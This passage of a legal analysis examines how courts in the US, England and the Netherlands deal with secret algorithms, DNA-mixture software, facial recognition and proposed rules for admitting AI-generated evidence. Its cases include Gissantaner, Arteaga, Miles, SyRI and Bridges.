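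A claim of secrecy failed in a Dutch case against X, formerly Twitter, under the same regulation. In October 2023 X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a privacy activist, and he asked for the data it held on him. He went to the Amsterdam district court without a lawyer and won in July 2024, in the *Beschikking van 4 juli 2024* (2024). X appealed. It had supplied only about a tenth of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), and cited possible "company secrets". ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that these supposedly included large parts of its internal notes on moderating his account. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos of the University of Amsterdam advised on whether the material counted as a trade secret at all. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him access, with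 a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

Much of what X withheld was a record of what it had done to one user. Such records are harder to defend as trade secrets than a formula because they are about him, and they may be more useful to him than the formula.

### When secrecy costs the deployer the case

The Houston teachers never got the formula used to score them, and this helped their case. Their school district used EVAAS, a system that predicts how well pupils should do from their earlier test results and credits or blames the teacher for the difference. In 2012 the district announced a goal of getting rid of 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated the method as a trade secret. In a passage of the ruling reproduced on the education historian Diane Ravitch's blog (2017), the district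 admitted that it did not check the scores or hire anyone else to check them. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. But he let the claim that the procedure was unfair go to trial. The Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public employer takes away a protected job, and a teacher who cannot check a score cannot show that a data-entry mistake or a software glitch produced it. Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, the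 remedy is to drop the policy and let the company keep its secret.

The court ruled only that the teachers had a case, and the district settled before a final judgment. Still, the ruling avoided most of the difficulties in Pickett. No expert had to spend months on code, SAS kept its trade secrets, and the judge did not need to understand the statistics. But the case produced no finding on whether the scores were accurate.

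The Dutch government lost in a similar way in 2020 over SyRI, a system that combined people's records from different agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. The claimants, who included privacy and civil rights groups, described SyRI as large-scale data mining, while the government described it as a simple comparison of records. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges said they could not tell who was right because the government had not shown them the model. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the judges were not persuaded the model had to be secret.

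That uncertainty weakened the state's case, since the state had to justify the intrusion into private life. The judges found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and held that the law authorising it breached Article 8. They made no finding that it had flagged the wrong people. South Wales Police had a comparable problem in Bridges, where the maker of its face-matching software would not disclose the training data.

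The burden of proof explains much of the difference between Loomis and SyRI. In both cases the court lacked the formula and could not check the result. The missing evidence counted against Loomis because he had to prove that something had gone wrong, and against the Dutch state because it had to prove that its system was justified. A challenger who expects a claim of secrecy therefore has reason to look for a legal question on which the deployer carries the burden. The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts the burden in some damages claims where a defendant will not disclose evidence.

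### What reading the code can settle

Pickett's lawyers argued that only a full review of the code could catch the errors in a program like TrueAllele. Their best example was the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers discovered a function that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation, without any warning to the user, when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The published descriptions of FST didn't mention the function, which overstated the case against defendants. None of FST's several validation studies had revealed the problem.

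STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is a weaker example. It also had coding errors, and the New Jersey judges wrote that these errors had led to false results in 60 cases. Two software engineers who advised the court said that 24 of those cases needed new likelihood ratios. But according to a newspaper report the judges cited, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. The judges also conceded that ordinary testing, not reading the code, had first exposed the errors. Forensic scientists' own guidelines for such software require testing but not code review.

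Testing has limits as well. The two engineers pointed out that TrueAllele can behave differently on samples unlike the ones in the studies, so a good record on a few hundred samples does not prove it is right about the next one. The technology group Upturn noted that the version used on the Jersey City revolver was newer than every study the prosecution cited. The fault in FST may also have entered the program after a validation study. If so, a test of the new version could have found it, provided someone knew there was a new version and chose samples that triggered the fault.

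Code is the best evidence of whether a program works as its makers describe, but reading it reveals little about how often the program is wrong in practice. The New Jersey court seems to have understood this, since its order covered test records, bug reports, design documents and change logs along with the code. The court also accepted that Adams needed to run the program, not just read it.

### Systems whose behaviour is not in the code

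With facial recognition, source code is much less useful. A modern face matcher is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of numbers called weights. Programmers don't write the weights themselves but use a training procedure that adjusts them, over a huge collection of photographs, until two pictures of the same person give similar results. In a search, the network turns the face into a list of numbers, and the software ranks the photographs in its database by how close their lists are to that one.

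The code for a face recognition system can be short and free of mistakes while the system is bad at recognising older women or people in blurry footage, because its accuracy depends on the weights, which depend on the training photographs. An expert who has the weights can run the network but cannot work out its error rate by looking at them. She has to test it on pictures of people whose identity she knows, taken in conditions like those of the case, and count the mistakes. The same is true of large language models, which have billions of weights and can give different answers to the same question. Disclosure of their source code alone would reveal almost nothing about how they behave.

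New Jersey analysts ran a facial recognition search with a still from footage of a robbery and found nobody. The New York police searched with a different still, picked by a detective, and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match" for the robber. Two witnesses then chose his photograph from a set of six. His lawyers asked for 13 things, including the source code, the edited versions of the image, the full list of candidates with their scores, the system's error rates and the analyst's training. Their expert wrote that he needed to know about the training data and how the system performed on people and images like those in the case.

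In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered the prosecution to provide everything Arteaga had requested about the facial recognition software used in his case, including its source code. Other defendants made the same requests, and in June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), stopped judges from granting them automatically. Police investigating a murder had run a search with an Instagram picture that an informant said belonged to a man called "Fat Daddy". The court held that the prosecution must identify the software, its version and its operator, give the available information on its error rates, and show how the police used it. This covers nearly everything Arteaga requested except the source code. Miles can have the code only if he shows a particular need for it, and his lawyer had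 told the judges that he did not know how helpful it would be.

The prosecution's earlier disclosures suggest that the judges had their priorities right. There seem to have been two searches, one that ranked Miles eighth in a list of ten and another that returned five pictures of him in the first five places. Perhaps the police used different databases, different software or an edited picture. The New Jersey State Police had no record of either search. Unlike the source code, a log would show which explanation is correct.

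| Record | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the program does what its makers describe | FST dropped DNA data without telling its users |
| Version history | Whether anyone tested the version in use | TrueAllele had changed since the studies of it |
| Test results | How often the system errs, and on whom | ProPublica's study of COMPAS scores and later arrests |
| Log of the particular use | What went in, what came out and who chose the result | Miles came eighth in one search and first in another |

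To get secret material, a defendant must show a particular need for it, which is difficult before he has seen any of it. New Jersey's judges had once overturned an order to disclose the algorithm in a ballistics system because the defence had offered nothing concrete to support it. Pickett and Arteaga succeeded because each had an expert who could say in detail what was missing, and Miles had none. The *Miles* ruling makes the basic records available without a showing of particular need, so a later defendant who can afford an expert can give that expert something to work from.

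## Deciding whether an expert or a machine's output may be heard

A party that has won access to test records or code still needs an expert to explain them, and the judge decides whether that expert may testify. American courts have changed their test for admitting such testimony more than once in the past century. DNA evidence best shows how these tests work, because courts disagreed about admitting it in the 1980s, resolved the question, and faced new disputes when labs began using software for part of the analysis.

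### From general acceptance to reliability

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted a psychologist to tell the jury that his blood pressure under questioning showed he was being truthful. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court did not allow the testimony, holding that experts could rely only on a principle that had "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

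A judge applying this test only has to find out what people in the field think of the science, without evaluating it herself. But the answer depends on whom she counts as the field, since polygraph examiners accept polygraphs and many psychologists do not. The test also excludes sound new methods until the field accepts them and admits unsound old ones for as long as their practitioners believe in them.

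In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over a morning-sickness drug, the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had displaced *Frye* in the federal courts. Trial judges became gatekeepers, who must check that expert testimony is reliable as well as relevant. The Court suggested that they consider:

1. whether anyone can test the technique, and has;
2. whether other scientists have reviewed it, usually before publication;
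3. its known or potential error rate, and any standards that control its use;
4. whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

None of the *Daubert* factors is decisive, and judges may consider others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and others who rely on experience. A tyre analyst had blamed a fatal blowout on a defect after inspecting the tyre by sight and touch, and the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony.

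The rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000 and tightened the rule in December 2023. Whoever offers an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. This standard of proof was not new. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that they added it to the text because many courts and litigants had been treating these requirements as questions of weight, which jurors decide.

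Suppose an engineer has tested a face matcher on passport photographs and wants to testify about a match from night-time street footage. Before the 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, many judges would have admitted the opinion and left the lawyers to raise the difference between the photographs and the footage in cross-examination. Now the side calling the engineer must first persuade the judge that the test results apply to such footage. State courts have their own rules, and New York courts still apply the *Frye* standard.

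English civil courts, including those hearing judicial reviews, first ask whether they need the expert, so the judges in the London facial recognition case could exclude Martin Utley's modelling without deciding whether it was sound. An American judge can also reject testimony that would not help, but must examine the method before admitting testimony that would. English civil judges mostly treat faults in the method as reasons to give the evidence less weight rather than exclude it, which does little harm when the same judge decides the facts.

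English criminal trials have jurors, so judges require expert evidence to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test much like *Daubert*'s. The government declined to legislate, and in 2014 the senior judges put a similar list of factors into their practice directions. The Court of Appeal has sometimes set a specific limit itself. In *R v Reed* (2009), it held that defendants could no longer contest a technique for analysing tiny DNA samples if there were more than 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, unless new scientific evidence emerged. A picogram is a trillionth of a gram, and a human cell holds about six picograms of DNA.

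### The blood on the watch

In 1987 somebody killed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter in the Bronx, and police found a speck of blood on the watch of a suspect, Jose Castro. Lifecodes, a private laboratory, reported that the blood matched Ponce's and that the chance of a coincidental match was below 1 in 100 million.

At the time, laboratories compared DNA as bands on X-ray film. On one film, the watch sample had two bands that Ponce's blood lacked, which Lifecodes attributed to contamination. Its analysts also matched, by eye, bands that were further apart than the company's own rule allowed. During a twelve-week hearing, scientists who had testified for each side met without the lawyers and signed a joint statement that the data were not reliable enough to show whether the samples matched.

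In *People v. Castro* (1989), the trial judge, Gerald Sheindlin, held that scientists generally accepted DNA typing, but that he also had to ask whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, had applied it properly to these samples. He excluded its finding that the blood matched that of the victim, Vilma Ponce, but was willing to admit the tests showing that the blood was not Castro's own, because it takes less to show that two samples differ than that they came from the same person. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, so Lifecodes's conclusion was correct even though its data could not support it.

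The dispute over forensic DNA did a lot of good. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, published reports on forensic DNA in 1992 and 1996. A working group sponsored by the FBI wrote laboratory guidelines, and Congress passed a law in 1994 that led to national quality standards. That year Eric Lander, the geneticist who had led the criticism of the DNA data in the Castro case, and Bruce Budowle of the FBI wrote in *Nature* that the dispute was over. Courts have since routinely admitted DNA profiles from a single person's blood or semen.

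Courts still had to address Sheindlin's separate question about the laboratory's own work. Rule 702 also distinguishes between a reliable method and its reliable application, and the next round of DNA litigation depended on that distinction.

### 7% of the DNA on a gun

That round is about DNA mixtures. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each place on the genome that a laboratory examines, one from each parent. A sample with five alleles at one place probably contains DNA from at least three people, but there could be a fourth if some of them share alleles or the equipment missed some. Analysts used to interpret mixtures by eye, and what they knew about the suspect could influence them. Mixtures became a bigger problem in the mid-2000s, when laboratories began testing the skin cells that people leave on steering wheels, phones and guns.

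Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele take over much of the sorting. They try many combinations of possible contributors, model how well each explains the data, and calculate a likelihood ratio for the suspect's presence in the mixture.

In September 2015 Daniel Gissantaner argued with neighbours in Michigan over parking. One of them called 911 and told the dispatcher that Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun. Police found a pistol in a locked chest in his house. The chest belonged to another resident, Cory Patton, who was also a convicted felon and had the only key. Patton told police that he had taken the gun from Gissantaner, and also that he had never seen Gissantaner with it. Federal prosecutors charged Gissantaner with possessing a firearm as a felon, which carried a sentence of 15 years to life. Their case rested mostly, perhaps entirely, on DNA.

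The Michigan State Police laboratory attributed the DNA to three people, although its analyst was open to the possibility of a fourth. STRmix estimated their shares at 68%, 25% and 7%. Gissantaner was consistent with the smallest, about 49 picograms, or eight or nine cells. The program gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. (The two 49s are a coincidence.)

Judge Janet Neff held a two-day hearing in May 2018 but still lacked a clear enough picture to rule, so she appointed two experts, Michael Coble and Dan Krane, and heard them in July 2019. Both thought STRmix was reliable in general. Coble would have admitted the result, noting that 45 American laboratories had done their own tests of the program. Krane thought its reliability on this kind of sample had not been proved, because the Michigan laboratory's summary of its tests did not identify the point at which a small contributor's DNA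 can no longer be distinguished from noise.

The government then produced a table of five earlier cases whose mixtures fell on either side of this one. The table did not give the likelihood ratios for those mixtures, or how often the program had wrongly included or excluded someone. On 16 October 2019, Neff excluded the evidence. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2019), she accepted that the program might work well elsewhere but found no adequate testing of it on a complex mixture with so small a contributor. When the government appealed, scholars of forensic evidence filed a brief on testing and peer review (*Amicus brief in Gissander*, Duke Law, 2020).

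On 5 March 2021 three appeal judges reversed Neff's decision. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, held that she had misapplied three of the *Daubert* factors. He found STRmix testable because scientists can run it on mixtures whose contributors they know, regardless of how good the tests had been. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed the program, at least two by people unconnected with its development, and he held that Neff was wrong to require independent authors. He also found that STRmix was generally accepted despite its critics, since over 45 laboratories used it.

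In the opinion, Sutton counted only one of Neff's neutral experts, Coble, as independent. The other, Krane, was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert and had already worked on the case for Gissantaner.

Sutton's reasoning is weakest on testability. The *Daubert* factor is whether a technique "can be (and has been) tested", and he wrote that the words in parentheses were unclear. If a technique only has to be testable, the factor excludes almost no software, since anyone can run a program on samples with known answers.

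Sutton had a better argument in the laboratory's records. The laboratory had tested mixtures with a 4% contributor, with a 26-picogram contributor, and with one at 3.2% and 32 picograms, all harder than Gissantaner's sample. The FBI had tested similar mixtures and published the results after peer review. The government had offered Neff more data, and she had declined it. But the fact that the laboratory tested these mixtures doesn't establish that it got them right. Sutton conceded that the laboratory might not have its false-positive rates, and said that if so, the defence could raise it in cross-examination.

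He also found it puzzling that Neff trusted STRmix's estimate that the contributor supplied 7% of the DNA but doubted its results for contributors at that level. This is less puzzling than he thought, because the shares come largely from the overall heights of the peaks, and a program could estimate them well while being overconfident about whose DNA made a particular small peak.

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised President Obama, reviewed software that interprets DNA mixtures and thought it reliable for three-person mixtures if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Defenders of one such program, STRmix, responded with an article pooling tests from 31 laboratories, many of them on mixtures with smaller contributors, and Judge Sutton relied on that article. Three months after his ruling, the government's measurement institute,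 NIST, published a draft review in which it found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable mixture analysis was.

Both judges applied the pre-2023 wording of Rule 702. The new wording gives some support to Neff, who treated the missing error rates as a gap the government had to fill, while Sutton left them for cross-examination. The new wording would probably not have changed the result, because Sutton also found that the laboratory had reliably applied the program.

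### What a ratio of 49 million means

The ratio has a precise meaning:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA data, if Gissantaner and two unknown people contributed) / P(DNA data, if three unknown people contributed)

As with the camera alerts, a juror has to multiply the ratio by the odds before the DNA evidence, which here come from everything else in the case. If those odds were 1 to a million, roughly the odds for somebody picked at random from a large city, the result would be odds of 49 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

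The Michigan laboratory also translated its ratios into words. It described any ratio of 10,000 or more as "very strong support", so the same phrase covers ratios of very different sizes.

| Odds before the DNA | Probability he contributed, ratio of 10,000 | Probability he contributed, ratio of 49 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99.9% | above 99.9999% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 50% | 99.98% |
| 1 to 1 million | 1% | 98% |
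| 1 to 330 million (the whole country) | 0.003% | 13% |

Gissantaner lived in the house, and a neighbour had reported him with a gun, so sensible starting odds that the DNA was his were much higher than 1 to a million. If the likelihood ratio was sound, the DNA was almost certainly his or a close relative's. A relative remained possible because the second hypothesis assumed unrelated strangers, and a brother's DNA would be far more likely than a stranger's to resemble his.

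Even so, neither 98% nor 99.9999% is the chance that he was guilty. He was charged with possessing the gun, and Sutton pointed out that eight or nine cells could have reached it from a shared kitchen or a handshake with Patton. To address that, an expert would need a second ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who grips a pistol leaves this little DNA half the time, and a housemate who never touches it does so one time in ten. The DNA would then be only five times more probable if he had held the gun, however precise the first ratio was.

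Even judges can commit the prosecutor's fallacy. Early in her opinion, Neff wrote that the ratio made it 49 million times more likely that the DNA was Gissantaner's than that it came from three strangers, though she noted that the laboratory's report had the precise wording. The Federal Judicial Center made the same mistake when it described the case for other judges. Jurors will make it too, since even the people who train judges do.

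There is also a limit to how far anyone can check so large a number. Among people who did not contribute to a mixture, a well-calibrated program's ratios must average 1, because

Σ P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂) × P(data | H₂) = Σ P(data | H₁) = 1

where H₁ is the hypothesis that includes the suspect, H₂ is the one that leaves him out, and the sum runs over all possible data. It follows that no more than one non-contributor in 49 million should get a ratio of 49 million or higher, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. One study that Sutton cited had compared mixtures with 300,000 people known not to be in them, and STRmix had correctly excluded 99.1%. Most of the false inclusions had low ratios, which is reassuring. But suppose the program produced ratios above 49 million fifty times more often than it should. A comparison of one mixture with 300,000 people would still probably turn up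 none. Testing can show that modest ratios behave properly, while confidence in the enormous ones depends mainly on the model.

### The same question in New York

A year before Sutton's ruling, New York's highest court was stricter in *People v. Williams* (2020), a Bronx murder case. Prosecutors had relied on two techniques that the city medical examiner's office used on DNA from a gun. One copied tiny samples more times than usual, and the other was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), the program in which code reviewers had found an undisclosed function. The trial judge had admitted both without a hearing on general acceptance.

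The Court of Appeals held that this was an error. The medical examiner's office had developed and tested FST and was the only laboratory using it, so the approval on record came largely from people with a stake in it. The judges wanted to hear from scientists with no such stake. They upheld the conviction because they thought the other evidence was strong enough without the DNA.

That July, a federal appeals court in the same city held in *United States v. Jones* that scientists did generally accept FST, even though only one laboratory had ever used it. The two courts, ruling within four months of each other, disagreed about whether acceptance by a developer's own colleagues could establish general acceptance. The nominal difference between *Frye* and *Daubert* does not explain the split, since both courts were deciding about general acceptance.

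In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court approved the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele after a trial judge had held a full hearing, even though people at the company that sells it had written much of the research. *Williams* is therefore better read as requiring a hearing than as banning such software. The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* were equally wary of studies by the developer, but they asked for the source code before deciding on admissibility.

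### How much science judges know

*Daubert* gave judges a job that few of them had trained for. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges across the United States. Most supported the gatekeeping role and said they found the *Daubert* factors useful. But when asked how they would apply each factor, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without understanding the science.

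In an experiment, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) sent 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual harassment suit with a description of a psychologist's study. The study was well designed in one version, while in others it had no control group, a confounding variable or an experimenter who knew which result to expect. They also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. About one judge in six would have admitted the evidence, and neither the flaws nor publication significantly affected that decision.

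More recently, Chorn and Kovera (2019) similarly found that varying the reliability and validity of the psychological test behind an expert's opinion did not influence judges, lawyers or mock jurors.

These results are old or come from psychology, and none of the studies involved software. The judges worked alone from short written descriptions, whereas in court they hear from lawyers whose job is to point out flaws such as a missing control group. Neff also had a year and a half, five expert or technical witnesses, and two more experts of her own. But she relied on the parties' experts to find the right questions, and for a defendant without a good expert, the Florida experiment may be quite realistic.

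Judges also have written guidance, though it goes out of date quickly. Neff cited the 2011 edition of the federal *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published the year John Buckleton, a New Zealand government scientist, created STRmix. That edition had a chapter on DNA but none on AI. The new edition has a chapter by Baker and Hobart that explains how AI systems work and how the existing rules on relevance, reliability and authenticity apply to them. The chapter is advisory, so judges must still decide under Rule 702 as it stands.

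### Output with no expert attached

Rule 702 covers testimony by witnesses. If an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, the other side can question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes this happening in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit to an expert who had used ChatGPT to help write his report. The difficult cases involve witnesses such as a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer, or a police officer who ran a face search and doesn't know how the software works. Neither is giving an expert opinion, and nobody can cross-examine the program.

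Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reported that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the evidence committee, argued for a new rule because a machine should have to pass *Daubert* if a human witness would. The committee responded with Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same content from a human would count as expert testimony.

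The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The objections came from several directions.

- **No need.** The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law up to January 2026 without finding an example.
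- **An open door.** The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, feared that the text would let in more unreliable evidence, as WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) sets out. A rule about AI without an expert could look like permission to do without one.
- **Too broad.** Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, suggested "computer-generated conclusions".

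Roth answered the second objection by saying that the existing rules already let parties offer such evidence without an expert, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for similar reasons, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. The failed search of the case law does not contradict this, because a search finds only cases in which somebody objected and a judge wrote about it. A defence lawyer who does not realise that software produced an exhibit will not object.

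On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but Furman's report includes a much better draft. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note suggests that judges consider:

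- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and can get access to it;
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how it works.

The note also recommends that judges usually exclude results nobody can explain, unless an expert shows how the developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate. Courts that admit results from neural networks would probably do so mostly under this exception, since developers can seldom explain a single result but can measure how often the results are wrong.

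The revised text would need a new round of public comment, and the committee chose not to start one until it had heard from technologists. No version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a group of corporations and defence lawyers, shows that the October symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

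The committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. With a face match, the jury needs to know whether the software is reliable, but with a video it may need to know whether the event took place. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would require a party who calls an item an AI fake to produce some evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Demand for the rule looks small so far. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January, 15 had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. He adds that a survey of challenges cannot count fakes that nobody questioned.

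Even a perfect Rule 707 would not cover many of the disputed systems. It would not apply in state courts or at sentencing, where judges see scores like those of COMPAS. At a trial like Francisco Arteaga's, prosecutors can call the two witnesses who picked out his photograph and leave out the face search that led police to him. No rule on expert evidence then requires anyone to show that the search software was reliable.

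## Deciding between experts who disagree

After both sides' experts have testified, a judge or jury must resolve their disagreement. A judge can do this in four ways.

A judge can find one expert more convincing than another. English judges must give reasons for such a choice, and they usually point to things a non-scientist can check: whether the expert conceded points when the facts required it, stayed within their field, and gave an account that fits the written records from the time. An expert can do all of this and still be wrong about the science.

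American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, and English civil judges can make the parties share one. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that implants caused disease. But only about one in five of the federal judges Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993 had ever made such an appointment. Neutral experts also come from the same small field as the parties' experts, which is why the appeal judges in *Gissantaner* discounted one of the two Judge Neff had appointed.

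A judge can make the experts talk to each other. English civil judges routinely order them to meet without the lawyers and write down what they agree on, what they don't, and why. Some judges then hear the experts together, taking them through the disputed points one at a time as they sit side by side. Australian courts developed this practice, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. These discussions get rid of disagreements about wording or about assumptions the lawyers supplied, but they do little good if neither expert has the data.

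A judge can also leave the experts' dispute unresolved and ask who was responsible for investigating the question. The equality argument in Edward Bridges's case against South Wales Police succeeded on this basis.

### The cameras in Cardiff

South Wales Police led the national testing of live facial recognition, using it at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software, NeoFace Watch, was made by the Japanese company NEC. It compared faces with a watchlist that usually held 400 to 800 people. When it raised an alert, an officer compared the camera image with the watchlist photo and decided whether to send colleagues over.

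Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice. On 21 December 2017 the cameras were in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, where the software raised ten alerts, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 they were outside a defence exhibition, where the software raised one alert, which was correct, and police made no arrests.

One of his complaints was about the public sector equality duty. The police's equality assessment, written in April 2017 when the trial began, considered only direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of their race or sex. It did not consider indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral burdens one group more, as a face matcher would if it made more mistakes with women.

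### Dr Jain and Mr Roberts

Bridges's expert was Anil Jain, a professor of computer science at Michigan State University. In a September 2018 statement, he explained that if a group is badly represented in a face matcher's training photographs, the software may wrongly flag or miss more of its members. The police did not seem to know what was in NEC's training photographs, so in his view they could hardly tell whether their software was biased.

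Paul Roberts, who ran the facial recognition business at an NEC subsidiary, responded two months later. He wrote that Jain had described products in general and that the description was not fully accurate for NeoFace. He said NEC's training photographs included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world. He would not release their exact makeup, which he said was commercially sensitive.

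Jain replied in January 2019 that Roberts's assurances weren't enough to rule out bias. He also conceded that he could not say whether the software discriminated, because he had not seen the data either.

Jain and Roberts disagreed less than it first appears. Jain had expertise in the field but did not know NeoFace itself, and Roberts, who did, would not let anyone examine it. Neither gave the court a test of how often NeoFace misidentified women or Black people. Even full disclosure of the training photographs would have been only indirect evidence, because a balanced collection does not guarantee equal error rates. Jain's second statement described a better method, a study of the match scores of men and women, including those who had not set off an alert.

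### One officer's figures

The nearest thing to a measurement came from Dominic Edgell, a police constable who went through the alerts from about a year of deployments.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell saw no sex bias in the worse figure for women. He attributed it mainly to two women on the watchlists whose features were so generic that they matched many strangers, a type of face the industry calls a "lamb". If every alert were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide about three times in a thousand. The alerts were not independent if two faces caused many of them, so Edgell may have been right. But lambs may themselves result from bias, because software trained on too few women might produce more lambs among women.

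He reported that 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones concerned people he classed as "white north European". That leaves about three false alerts for everybody else. If one passer-by in 20 belonged to another group, white people were more than three times as likely as the others to set off a false alert. If one in 100 did, the others were about one and a half times as likely as white people to do so. The police could not know which proportion was closer to the truth, because the system deleted every face that did not produce an alert. The deletion protected privacy, but it also removed the information needed to check for bias in live use.

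### "An air of unreality"

In September 2019, in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, High Court judges Haddon-Cave and Swift dismissed the whole claim and found "an air of unreality" about the equality complaint. Nobody had suggested that the police knew, or should have known, in April 2017 that the software might treat groups differently, and even by the hearing there was no firm evidence that it did. Jain had not commented on the accuracy of this particular product. He had said that police who did not know the training data would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased, and the judges answered, "The opposite is, of course, also true."

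The judges added that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it, and they thought the police were right to keep reviewing the system during its trial. They called the argument that the force should have gathered more information "mere speculation".

The reasoning makes sense if Bridges had to prove bias. But only the police and NEC could have found out whether the system was biased, and on this approach a force that never checked would always defeat a claim of bias.

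### Whose job it was to look

In August 2020, three Court of Appeal judges reversed this part of the ruling in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*. They wrote that rejecting the complaint because nobody had shown bias was "to put the cart before the horse". They treated the equality duty as a duty to make reasonable enquiries about what a public body does not yet know.

The judges then rejected each part of the police's defence. Having an officer check each alert was not enough, because people also misidentify strangers, as English judges regularly warn juries, and because the checks produce no information about the software. Edgell, who was not a technical expert, had counted alerts when he needed to know who had walked past without causing one. The police had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges sued, and Roberts withheld the details needed to test what he said.

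The judges declined to choose between Jain and Roberts, saying that to do so "would not be appropriate in a claim for judicial review, still less on appeal". They did not need to, because they took from Jain only the proposition that face recognition programs sometimes have a bias, and Roberts's account of the care NEC took to avoid it hardly contradicted that. Nobody could dispute that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through an independent check, that this program was free of unacceptable bias. NEC might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but the duty belonged to the police, who could not delegate it to a supplier.

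The force was running a trial, but that did not help its case either. The High Court had thought it enough at that stage to review events as they went along. The appeal judges held that the duty is the same in a trial and that gathering information matters, if anything, more before or during one. Deployers therefore cannot argue that a pilot lowers the duty, and a pilot is usually when changing supplier or settings is cheapest.

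### What a duty to look can settle

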